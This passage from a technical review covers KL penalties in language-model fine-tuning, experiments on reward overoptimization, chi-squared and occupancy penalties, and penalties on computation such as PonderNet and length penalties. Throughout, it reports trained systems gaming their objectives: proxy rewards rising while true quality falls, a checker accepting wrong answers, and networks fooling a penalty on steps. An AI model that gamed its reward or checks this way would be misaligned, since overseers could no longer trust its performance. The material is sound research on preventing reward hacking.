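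If the reference answers a question correctly with probability p, the exact optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), by exp(1/β). This factor is always greater than one, so for every k, the optimum is more likely than the reference to succeed at least once in k attempts.

Suppose the reference solves each of ten questions 20% of the time. Its accuracy is 20% with one attempt and 99% with twenty. If training leaves the model always right on seven questions and always wrong on three, its accuracy is 70% with either one attempt or twenty. On those three questions, training has moved the model away from the target, and the model would have scored better without it.

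Neither explanation of lost variety accounts for the fall in accuracy by itself. A narrow target concentrates on the answers with the highest reward, and Dymetman's mechanism concentrates on a few correct answers. A model that always gave the same correct answer would succeed on every attempt, so for accuracy to fall, the model must also become fixed on wrong answers. One plausible cause is that the network uses the same weights for every question, so a habit of committing to one approach, learned on questions where it works, carries over to questions where it fails.

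Training towards the filtered model with other divergences seems to help. Dymetman reports that Kruszewski and colleagues used a family of divergences that runs from one direction of KL to the other, and that those closer to the direction he recommends gave more varied answers with somewhat lower precision.

### Limited capacity

The largest mismatch is in accuracy. Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and the reference solves a hard mathematics problem once in a million attempts. At β = 0.001, tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰⁰, so the optimum practically never gets the problem wrong. The Qwen3-1.7B model that Lu and colleagues trained at this coefficient answered only 54% of the test questions correctly. Some of that shortfall is a failure to generalize from the training questions, but a small model trained this way is also unlikely to solve every hard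 problem in its training set.

The KL penalty is too small to explain why a model solves a problem only once in a million attempts. Going from that rate to certain success takes 13.8 nats of KL divergence, which at β = 0.001 subtracts only 0.014 from a reward of 1. If the penalty measured the computation needed to solve the problem, that computation would be small relative to the reward, and the model should solve it.

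To match the filtered model token by token, a network needs to compute, after each token, how likely the reference is to reach a correct answer from there. The twist functions estimate this probability, and for a hard problem, computing it can be as difficult as finding the solution. Dymetman cites proofs that even some simple tests of correctness produce filtered models that no standard language model can match. This is a real computational limit, but the divergence doesn't reflect it, just as it didn't for the memorized code and the product of two primes.

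A defender of the computational reading could set aside the developer's β and infer an effective one from behavior. If a model's accuracy on a question rises from 20% to 50%, the odds of a correct answer have quadrupled, which corresponds to β = 0.72, however small the coefficient in the training code. This effective β might then represent the network's limits. But it would be useful only if the same factor applied to every question, or at least to every question of a similar kind. The fall in accuracy over many samples suggests that it doesn't, since the odds must have fallen on some questions while rising on others.

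Computation is more likely to reduce the distance that remains between the model and π\*. Zhao and colleagues got almost exact samples from a target limited to stories that the classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Rejection sampling from the reference can need hundreds of thousands of draws to do this, while sequential Monte Carlo with learned twist functions needed far fewer. Using more partial texts brought its samples closer to the target. But the remaining distance also includes failures of training, so it isn't a clean measure of scarce computation. The toy model that wrote only 000 was well short of its optimum, although copying the previous token would have taken no more computation.

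## Whether a limit on KL limits reward hacking in experiments

A model kept near its reference may behave better, even if it misses the exact optimum. To test this, researchers train the model to maximize a flawed proxy reward and measure the quality of its outputs with a more reliable gold reward. Reward hacking, or overoptimization, happens when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls.

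### Gold reward as a function of divergence

The standard design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, stood in for people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of replies, and Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

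The gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Writing d for √KL, they found that two simple curves fit the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and on the method. Scores are in standard deviations of the gold reward, and the starting model scores 0. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25 nats, and it is back to 0 at 25 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold reward began to fall at a higher divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 draws, about 6 nats, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws, about 10 nats. They calculated the best-of-n divergences as log n − (n−1)/n, which is an upper bound, so some of these values may be too high.

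The reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the gold reward and found that this curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL.

The fall in gold score shows that the proxy's errors are not both independent of the gold reward and light-tailed. If they were, the gold reward would keep rising, by a theorem of Kwa and colleagues. For example, if the proxy equaled the gold reward plus independent normal noise with three times the gold reward's variance, every 4 points of proxy reward would bring 1 point of gold reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. A proxy might learn, for instance, that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length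 after it stops helping.

They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. So best-of-n diverged less, even though it does more computation per answer. When they optimized models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same small proxy, the gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, although the larger model does about five times as much arithmetic per token. The KL at the peak depends much more on the reward model than on the computation available to the policy.

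### The penalty compared with stopping early

In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues added an explicit KL penalty to the reward and varied its size. At any given KL divergence, the penalized runs had higher proxy reward than the unpenalized ones but no measurable gain in gold reward. The penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, which had the same effect on it as stopping an unpenalized run at the same KL. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, they set it to zero in all their other experiments.

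The formula predicts the extra proxy reward, because no policy with the same divergence earns more proxy reward than the reward-tilted reference. But that extra reward is an advantage only if the proxy is right. The result supports the participant in the online discussion who expected any reasonable limit on how far the policy moves to work about as well as the KL term.

Gao and colleagues caution that the finding could be very sensitive to their training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy, which slowed the growth of KL even without the penalty. They don't know why this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the penalty did.

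With early stopping, it is hard to know when to stop. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that the true reward may start to fall before the proxy stops improving, so a developer can't safely wait for the proxy to plateau and needs independent evidence of quality. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward hacking detector for this. Stopping Llama2-7B's training when the detector raised an alarm gave higher win rates, as judged by GPT-4, than training with a KL penalty. The paper attributes this to the penalty also keeping the model from good policies further from the reference policy. But a fixed β requires independent evidence too, because it only determines where the run settles, and the developer still has to know whether that is before or after the true reward peaks.

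### How much divergence the feedback can support

A proxy trained on more human comparisons should tolerate more optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much more. They assume that the gold rewards of possible replies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the reference chooses among replies without regard to reward. If developers have M comparisons and allow a divergence of K nats, the gain in gold reward is at most

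σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The first part, σ√(2K), is the approximate gain from a weak tilt, and here it is a ceiling. The second part is a ceiling on what the comparisons can teach. Suppose p is 1%. Ten thousand comparisons then support about 5.3 nats of useful divergence, and a million support about 9.9. A hundred times as much data raises the ceiling on the gain by only 37%. Spending more KL than the data support brings no further gain and risks overoptimization.

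To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies on M of its comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They measured the highest gold reward that each proxy could reach through best-of-n. For proxies of 0.6 billion parameters, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M itself. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain, but each additional comparison clearly adds less than the one before. Reweighting the samples by exp(reward/β) gave the same pattern. Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies, so whether reinforcement learning follows the formula is untested.

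Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, would add b · d · log k to the final gold score. The calculation assumes that the distances d of the rounds add up and the constants stay the same, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become too short.

### A penalty that grows faster than KL

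KL depends on the density ratio only through its logarithm, so it only weakly discourages a large increase in the probability of a rare output. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, points out that KL gives no protection between two outputs to which the reference model assigns equal probability. Any error in the proxy reward therefore directly changes their relative odds.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is too weak to prevent overoptimization and propose adding a penalty on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which grows with the density ratio itself:

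χ²(π‖π_ref) = ½ · (E_π[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − 1)

If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under combined KL and χ² penalties never makes an output more than 1 + R/β times as likely as the reference policy does. Under KL alone, the limit is exp(R/β). At R = 1 and β = 0.1, adding the χ² penalty lowers the limit from about 22,000 to 11.

In the counterexample, the reference answers one prompt with a safe reply, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare replies each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of labeled comparisons. One is worth 1 and the other is worthless. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to another worthless reply. There is at least a 6% chance that neither rare reply appears in the data, in which case the learner can't tell which one is good and may pick the wrong one. The table gives the results of a wrong pick when n = 1,000.

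| β | KL penalty: probability of the wrong pick | True reward | χ² and KL penalties: probability of the wrong pick | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1% | 0.46 | 0.2% | 0.40 |
| 0.072 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.49 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.50 |

The untrained reference earns 0.25. With the KL penalty alone, β = 0.2 works well on this prompt. But the construction includes a second prompt whose replies differ only slightly in reward, and a β that large leaves too much probability on the worse ones. No single β suits both prompts. Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall under the KL penalty therefore shrinks only as fast as 1/log n, where n is the number of comparisons, while under their method it shrinks as fast as 1/√n. With a million comparisons, these rates give 0.07 and 0.001, ignoring constant factors.

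The main theorem bounds the trained model's shortfall against any other policy by a constant times √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons and C is the other policy's average density ratio relative to the reference. So the trained model does nearly as well as any policy whose outputs the reference already produces reasonably often. The same guarantee takes about a hundred times as much data for a policy with C = 100 as for one with C = 1. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the best penalized policy and that people's choices reflect the true reward, with some noise. It therefore covers errors from having too few comparisons, but not errors from labelers who consistently prefer flattery.

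The three-response example is a case of that kind. A χ² penalty tuned to earn the same reward as the KL optimum for β = 0.5 makes C 7.7 times as likely as the reference does, while the KL penalty makes it 10.3 times as likely. If C does hidden harm equal to 3 units of reward, the χ² policy's expected reward minus this harm is 0.23, slightly more than the reference's, while the KL policy's is less than the reference's.

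Huang and colleagues tested their method, χPO, against DPO on a standard summarization dataset and reported win rates. DPO is based on the KL penalty.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, β = 0.05 and one pass, the two methods perform within each other's margin of error. The χ² term matters when developers optimize harder, and it makes a badly chosen β much less damaging. However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. DPO learns from a fixed set of replies, and its win rate at β = 0.05 falls with each extra pass over them, even though the penalty stays the same, so some of the damage must come from how training proceeds.

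### Penalizing where an agent ends up

When a language model writes a single reply, a penalty on its actions and a penalty on the outcome are equivalent. But an agent that acts many times can diverge only slightly at each step and still end up in states its reference would never reach. Cohen and colleagues made a similar point about divergence per token. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a controller that doses insulin for a diabetic patient and whose proxy reward prioritizes saving money on insulin. The trained controller gives slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, and the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range.

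They propose penalizing the divergence between occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there. Their theorem starts from the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward on the reference's own behavior. Measured in standard deviations,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

where χ² is the divergence between the occupancy measures, without the factor of ½ in Huang and colleagues' definition. If r = 0.8, a policy that gains one standard deviation of proxy reward with a χ² of 1 must gain at least half a standard deviation of true reward. With a χ² of 4, the right-hand side is negative, so the policy may be worse than the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a guarantee of this kind.

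They tested the penalties in four simulations where the proxy was known to be hackable. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs, with the best coefficient for each penalty.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
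| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Every penalty in the table prevented the disasters that training without one caused. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, though, the ordinary KL penalty on actions only kept the agent about as good as its reference. Penalizing states and actions together did better in all four tests. For glucose, changing what the penalty measured mattered more than replacing KL with χ². In a fifth test, with a language model, χ² scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, a difference within the variation between runs.

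Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best coefficients using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. Their long-horizon tests also used simulators, not language models with tools. The researchers expect the distinction to matter for language models with tools, because a tool or a person's reply can turn a small change in one message into a very different situation.

### Combining the reference with the reward

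Several methods from 2026 change how much weight the reference gets. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, raise the reference to a power α before tilting it:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α · exp(r(y)/β)

An α above 1 sharpens the reference and an α below 1 flattens it. Wang and colleagues choose the weights on the reference and the reward by trying the policy on a small sample of questions with known answers. They allow the reward's weight to be negative, in case the reward favors wrong answers. For questions with two possible answers, they derive the best weights by assuming that each model's errors are normally distributed. If the reference and the reward favor the right answer by the same margin on average, but the reward's errors are independent of the reference's and have four times the variance, the reference should get four times the weight. Wang and colleagues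 report that calibrating the weights made models more robust to reward hacking on visual questions and mathematics.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, penalize divergence from both the original model and the current one. This is equivalent to a single KL penalty against a blend of the two, π₀^α · π_t^(1−α). If each update reaches its exact optimum, the policy converges to the original model with its probabilities reweighted by exp(r/(αβ)), where r is the reward and β is the penalty coefficient. The blend therefore doesn't permit unlimited drift, as resetting the reference does. With α = 0.1, the result is the same as under an ordinary KL penalty against the original model with a coefficient a tenth as large.

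He and colleagues' two versions won 59% and 60% of comparisons with standard PPO, as judged by another language model. They also earned more reward at the same divergence, but that reward came from a reward model, and Gao and colleagues showed that such a gain may not be real. The judge's preferences are better evidence, though not a gold reward.

In theory, resetting the reference only amounts to a smaller penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) found that the proxy reward roughly agreed with this, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The paper attributes the difference to the path that training takes. Resets therefore reduced reward hacking in this experiment, even though moving the reference removes the theoretical guarantee. Neither β nor the formula for the optimum would have predicted this.

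### Safeguard or regularizer

For one training method and one reward model, KL is a good guide to when optimization stops helping, but it is a poor guide across methods. In long tasks, a small divergence per action can accompany a large change in outcomes. A KL penalty also can't correct a bad reference policy. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a checker accepts some wrong answers, and training can either suppress these hacks or spread them. Where training suppressed them, raising the KL coefficient β to 0.3 pulled the policy back to the reference's mixture of right answers and hacks, and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Where training spreads the hacks, the same pull would help.

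These results fit best with the view that a KL limit acts as a regularizer. In statistics, a regularizer keeps a model from fitting the noise in limited data, and it should weaken as the data improve. In Aouad and colleagues' formula, the useful KL budget rises with the number of comparisons, and the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues derive shrinks as the proxy's correlation with the true reward grows. Neither the budget nor the penalty depends on how much computation the policy can do.

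Staying close to the reference policy prevents the worst failures, as the mild-optimization reading predicts, but the experiments give little reason to prefer a KL penalty to other ways of stopping at the same distance. A quantilizer's limit on harm holds even if nobody knows what is wrong with the reward, but in these experiments, finding the right β or the right time to stop usually required an independent measure of the true reward, which developers lack when they most need the safeguard.

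## Training objectives that charge for computation directly

Some training objectives, unlike the penalties discussed so far, count the steps a system runs, and their coefficients determine how heavily they penalize that computation. Such objectives predate reasoning models by several years.

### Adaptive computation time

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and normally updates its internal state once per item, whether the item is easy or hard. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let the network repeat the update and learn when to stop. After each update, an extra output called the halting unit produces a number between 0 and 1. For each item, the network does the following:

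1. Run an update and add the new halting value to a running total.
2. Repeat until the total reaches 0.99.
3. Output a weighted average of the results of all the updates, using the halting values as weights. The last update gets whatever weight is left, so that the weights add up to 1.

If N is the number of updates and R is the last weight, the "ponder cost" of the item is N + R. Training minimizes

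prediction error + τ · (N + R)

with the ponder cost added up over all items. The coefficient τ is the price of one update, measured in prediction error.

Suppose the halting values are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The total passes 0.99 at the third update, so N is 3, the weights are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the ponder cost, N + R, is 3.3. The cost includes R because N is a whole number and usually stays the same when the network changes slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. R changes smoothly. If training raises the first halting value to 0.4, R falls to 0.2 and the cost to 3.2.

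The ponder cost still jumps when an update drops out. When the first halting value reaches 0.59, the third update is no longer needed and the ponder cost falls from 3.01 to 2.41. *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) illustrates the same kind of jump. Graves ignores the jumps in training and reduces only R.

Without a penalty on computation, the networks tend to keep updating for as long as they can. With one, the result depends heavily on its size, τ. Graves tried values from 0.0001 to 1 and trained 20 networks at each. One task was to determine whether a list of up to 64 nonzero numbers contained an odd number of ones. Networks limited to one update got almost 40% of the lists wrong, where guessing gets 50% wrong, while networks with τ at 0.03 or below averaged under 5%. On a task with chains of logical operations, the errors practically vanished for τ up to 0.01. At higher penalties,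 the networks went back to a single update and did no better than ordinary ones. On addition, every penalty worked, and the networks with the highest penalties used about one update per digit. On sorting, the best networks halved the error rate from 12% to 6% but did about nine times as much computation.

Graves calls the sensitivity to τ a weakness and notes that there is no obvious way to choose τ. He adds that a more principled choice should be possible if one knew the financial cost of both an error and a unit of computing time.

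A direct penalty on computation can also fail to track how much a network computes. Graves tried penalizing the expected number of updates, calculated as if the network halted at random with the probability given by each halting value. The networks learned to set the first halting value just below the threshold and keep the later ones at zero until they had finished computing. If the first value is 0.98 and the network stops at update 20, the expected number is 0.98 · 1 + 0.02 · 20 = 1.38, so the network runs twenty updates but is penalized for fewer than two. The last result gets a weight of only 0.02, but the networks compensated by producing much larger numbers at the last update.

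The method also gives some evidence that entropy is an imperfect measure of effort. Graves trained networks to predict the next character of Wikipedia text. The networks ran extra updates at the spaces between words, and even more at commas and full stops. They ran no extra updates at ID numbers, where the next digit is unpredictable and the prediction therefore has high entropy, because further computation wouldn't improve a guess about a random digit.

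### PonderNet's prior on the number of steps

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, replaced the ponder cost with a KL divergence. After each step n, their network outputs λₙ, the probability of halting now if it hasn't halted already. The probability of halting at exactly step n is therefore

pₙ = λₙ · (1 − λ₁) · (1 − λ₂) · … · (1 − λₙ₋₁)

When in use, the network halts at random with these probabilities and gives its current answer. Training minimizes

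Σ pₙ · (error of the answer at step n) + β · KL(p‖p_G)

The reference p_G is the geometric distribution that results from halting with the same probability λ_p at every step. Its mean is 1/λ_p steps, so λ_p = 0.1 gives about ten.

This KL term does charge for computation, and the reason is that the distributions are over step counts and not over answers. The geometric distribution gives step n a probability of λ_p · (1 − λ_p)ⁿ⁻¹, whose logarithm falls by the same amount with every further step. Substituting it into the definition of the divergence gives

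KL(p‖p_G) = log(1/λ_p) + (E[n] − 1) · log(1/(1 − λ_p)) − H(p)

where E[n] is the average number of steps and H(p) is the entropy of the stopping time. (Cutting the prior off at a maximum number of steps only adds a constant.) The middle term is a fixed price per step. With λ_p = 0.1 it is 0.105 nats, or about 0.001 units of prediction error at the paper's β of 0.01. With λ_p = 0.9 it is 2.3 nats.

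The entropy term complicates matters, because it rewards the network for varying when it stops. Take a network that halts at random with a constant probability, under a prior averaging ten steps:

| Average steps | KL from the prior (nats) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.33 |

The penalty applies to networks that stop sooner than the prior as well as those that stop later. If a network always stops at the same step, its stopping distribution has zero entropy, and each further step adds 0.105 nats to the penalty.

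Banino and colleagues use the KL term to keep the network trying different stopping times and to discourage it from running longer than the prior. They didn't set out to minimize the number of steps, which they argue isn't necessarily a good objective. In one experiment with a prior averaging ten steps, the networks settled at about three and still solved the odd-or-even task. The divergence is zero when the stopping times match the prior, so the KL term was pulling the networks towards ten, and the reduction must have come from the rest of the training. Banino and colleagues attribute it to a form of Occam's razor. Only the prior averaging about one step, which penalized each extra step much more heavily, made the task unsolvable.

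The networks trained on lists with up to 48 nonzero numbers. On lists with 49 to 96, PonderNet remained almost perfect and raised its average to about five steps, while the network that used adaptive computation time did no better than chance. On a set of 20 question-answering tasks, PonderNet took 1,658 steps to solve them all, compared with 10,161 for a similar model that used adaptive computation time.

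PonderNet also has stability problems. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trained a baseline with a similar objective to add binary numbers. The baseline's results depended on the order of the training data, and it often learned to halt at nearly the same step every time, even with an entropy bonus.

### Stopping partway through a network

Ordinary networks can also stop early. Banino and colleagues describe a method from Bolukbasi and colleagues (2017) that ends an existing network's forward pass once the layers run so far have probably produced the right answer. If a 12-layer network can stop after layer 4 and does so on 60% of its inputs, it runs 0.6 · 4 + 0.4 · 12 = 7.2 layers on average, 40% fewer than the full 12. The developer controls the trade-off between computation and accuracy by setting the confidence required to stop.

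PonderNet can similarly adjust depth by learning how many times to apply a transformer's layers. On questions that required linking facts stored in different places, it got 97.9% right, compared with 85.6% for the model with adaptive computation time.

### How a price per token moves the best stopping point

A reasoning model can adjust its computation more simply, by writing a longer or shorter reasoning trace before it answers. Suppose its chance of answering an easy question correctly after n tokens is 0.9 · (1 − e^(−n/1000)). This chance approaches 90%, and most of the gain comes in the first few thousand tokens. On a hard question, progress is four times slower, so 4,000 replaces 1,000 in the formula. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus γ for each token.

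The best place to stop is where the next token raises the chance of being right by exactly γ. For the easy question, this gives n = 1000 · log(0.9/(1000γ)). The formula for the hard question is the same, with 4,000 in place of 1,000.

| Price per token (γ) | Easy question: best length | Chance of being right | Hard question: best length | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 4,500 | 89% | 12,500 | 86% |
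| 0.0001 | 2,200 | 80% | 3,200 | 50% |
| 0.0003 | 1,100 | 60% | 0 | 0% |

At the lowest penalty per token, the model should use almost three times as many tokens on the hard question as on the easier one. At the highest penalty, it shouldn't attempt the hard question, because even the first token raises the chance of a correct answer by only 0.000225, which is less than the penalty for that token.

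Many training recipes avoid this by charging only for correct answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the usual formula:

reward = 1 − γ · length if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

Giving up now earns nothing, so the model should always try. In the example at γ = 0.0003, the best length for the hard question rises from zero to about 1,500 tokens, which gives a 28% chance of a correct answer. But the paper reports that naively adding such a penalty often lowers accuracy, and one reason it gives is that the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the question.

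### Length penalties in reasoning models

Moonshot AI trained *Kimi k1.5* (2025) with a length penalty that gave shorter correct answers more reward. The penalty was one of several methods, including model merging, used to turn a model that writes long reasoning traces into one that writes short ones. The long version scored 77.5 on AIME and 96.2 on MATH500, an easier set of problems, while the short version scored 60.8 and 94.6. The drop was much larger on the harder problems, but the scores don't separate the penalty's effect from that of the other methods.

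Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, measured the effect of the price itself. Their reward is

reward = 1 − α · σ((length − mean)/SD) if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

The mean and standard deviation (SD) are for the lengths of the model's correct answers to the same question, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length earns 0.90, an answer one SD shorter earns 0.95, and an answer one SD longer earns 0.85. Any correct answer earns more than a wrong one.

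The formula compares lengths within each question, so the penalty per token differs between questions. Near the average length, it is α/(4 · SD), where SD is the standard deviation of lengths for that question. With α = 0.2, that is 0.00025 when the SD is 200 tokens and 0.000025 when it is 2,000.

They took a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, trained it for only 100 steps, and tested it on MATH500, AIME 2024 and GSM8K (grade-school math problems). Each cell gives the average number of tokens per answer and the accuracy.

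| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,626 / 92.6% | 4,044 / 93.3% | 13,173 / 55.7% |
| α = 0 | 1,346 / 93.6% | 3,340 / 92.7% | 11,725 / 53.7% |
| α = 0.05 | 943 / 92.7% | 3,259 / 92.3% | 10,768 / 56.0% |
| α = 0.1 | 813 / 91.7% | 2,824 / 92.1% | 10,893 / 51.3% |
| α = 0.2 | 249 / 88.9% | 1,978 / 88.3% | 9,209 / 53.3% |
| α = 0.4 | 106 / 82.3% | 1,719 / 83.3% | 9,832 / 51.3% |

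At α = 0.1, the model uses 30% fewer tokens on MATH500 than before training and loses about one point of accuracy. Over half of that saving appears at α = 0, where there is no length penalty. Arora and Zanette suggest this is because the model hadn't been through reinforcement learning before, or because the training problems were too easy. The penalty accounts for the rest. It also shortens answers to easy problems more than hard ones. Raising α from 0 to 0.2 removes 82% of the tokens on GSM8K and 21% on AIME, though accuracy on GSM8K falls by almost five points. AIME has only 30 questions, so differences of a few points on it may be noise.

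Training worked better than cutting answers off at a fixed length. With a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer, the original model averaged 3,321 tokens on MATH500 and got 88.6% right, so its answers were longer on average and less accurate than those of the model trained at α = 0.1.

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which distorts the KL penalty and can also cancel the chosen weight α of the length penalty. Suppose every answer to a question is correct, so the rewards differ only because of length and are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. Their standard deviation is α/√12. The shortest answer's reward is α/2 above the average, so after division its advantage is √3, whatever the value of α. When Arora and Zanette left the division in, length and accuracy both fell sharply.

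### Training to a requested budget

One value of α produces one model with one habit of length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, instead trained a model to follow a budget in the prompt. They added "Think for n tokens" to each training question, with n chosen at random between 100 and 4,000, and used the reward

reward = (1 if correct, else 0) − 0.0003 · |n − actual length|

A correct answer that misses the requested length by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7, whether it is too long or too short. The formula therefore penalizes missing the requested length rather than using computation. If the prompt asks for 2,000 tokens, a model that could solve the problem in 500 still earns a higher reward by writing 2,000.

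A second version, L1-Max, treats the request as a ceiling. A wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns

0.5 + 0.0003 · (n − actual length), limited to between 0 and 1

With a budget of 2,048 tokens, a correct answer gets a reward of 0.5 if it uses the whole budget, 0.8 if it stops 1,000 tokens early, and 0.2 if it runs over by 1,000, so every token lowers the reward.

Both versions started from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. On mathematics, the first version's average trace length was within about 3% of the requested length. On other subjects the error was 20% to 40%, mostly because the model didn't need long traces for general-knowledge questions. The first version was about 1% less accurate than the same model trained without a length constraint. L1-Max was as accurate as the unconstrained model and often used as few as half the tokens of the first version. At budgets of 512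 and 1,024 tokens, both versions were 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than S1, a method that cuts the model off at the limit or adds the word "Wait" to make it continue.

Each doubling of length raised accuracy by about the same amount. Where that holds, the best length under a fixed penalty per token is inversely proportional to the penalty.

### Deciding whether and how long to think

Other methods let the model decide how much to reason. *Learning When to Think* (2025) uses several stages of reinforcement learning to teach models like DeepSeek-R1 when to reason at all. In *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a visual question-answering model to choose both the kind of reasoning and its length.

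Their method has the model try each question several times and treats the share of successful attempts as a measure of difficulty. It then compares the attempts in pairs. If attempts i and j have rewards Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the score of i against j is

- on easy questions, Rᵢ − Rⱼ − κ · D if both are correct
- on medium questions, Rᵢ − Rⱼ
- on hard questions, Rᵢ − Rⱼ + κ′ · D if i is correct and longer and j is wrong

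In all other cases, the score depends only on the rewards. D is the difference in length, measured in standard deviations and restricted to between −1 and 1, and the developer chooses the constants κ and κ′. The training signal for an attempt is the average of its scores against all the others.

On hard questions, the formula rewards length. Real computing limits don't reward using more computation, so the formula is better described as a rule for allocating effort than as a penalty on effort. The model's success rate determines whether a question counts as hard, so a hard question can become easy during training, and the formula then penalizes length.

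A further 10% of the reward for a correct answer depends on whether the model used the right kind of reasoning, such as not processing images when the question was only about text. Chen and colleagues report that the system handles 1.7 to 3.6 times as many questions per second as models that call external image tools, and that its accuracy is competitive. That gain comes largely from not running the tools, so it doesn't measure how much the length rule saved.

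The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes related methods that penalize each token more heavily on easy prompts than on hard ones. It also describes DeCS, whose developers found that ordinary length penalties discourage necessary tokens in long correct answers while rewarding redundant ones in short answers. DeCS therefore looks for the shortest opening part of a trace that already leads to the right answer and penalizes only what comes after it.

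*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides the penalty among the steps of a trace. It measures how much each step raises the log-probability of the correct answer and gives no credit to steps that don't raise it. This increase is an information measure, like the KL divergence, but here it helps distinguish useful from useless computation, and the penalty is still on length.

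### What a length price leaves out

The number of tokens in one trace measures only part of the computation used to produce an answer. Best-of-10 sampling with 1,000-token answers generates 10,000 tokens, but a length penalty in training applies to each answer separately. The trace also leaves out the computation a tool does when the model runs a program or crops an image. Chen and colleagues partly address this omission by having the model generate, as tokens, the images that tools previously produced.

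Tokens also differ in how much computation they require. Arora and Zanette point out that in attention, where each token draws on all earlier ones, computation grows with the square of the sequence length, and the memory holding the earlier tokens grows in proportion to the length. One trace of 10,000 tokens involves about 50 million pairs of tokens, while ten traces of 1,000 involve 5 million in total. With a fixed penalty per token, the total penalty is the same in both cases. The differences between models are larger still. Aggarwal and Welleck compare L1 with Llama-3.3-70B at about 820 tokens per answer, where they are about equally accurate, but Llama has nearly 50 times as many parameters and does far more arithmetic per token.

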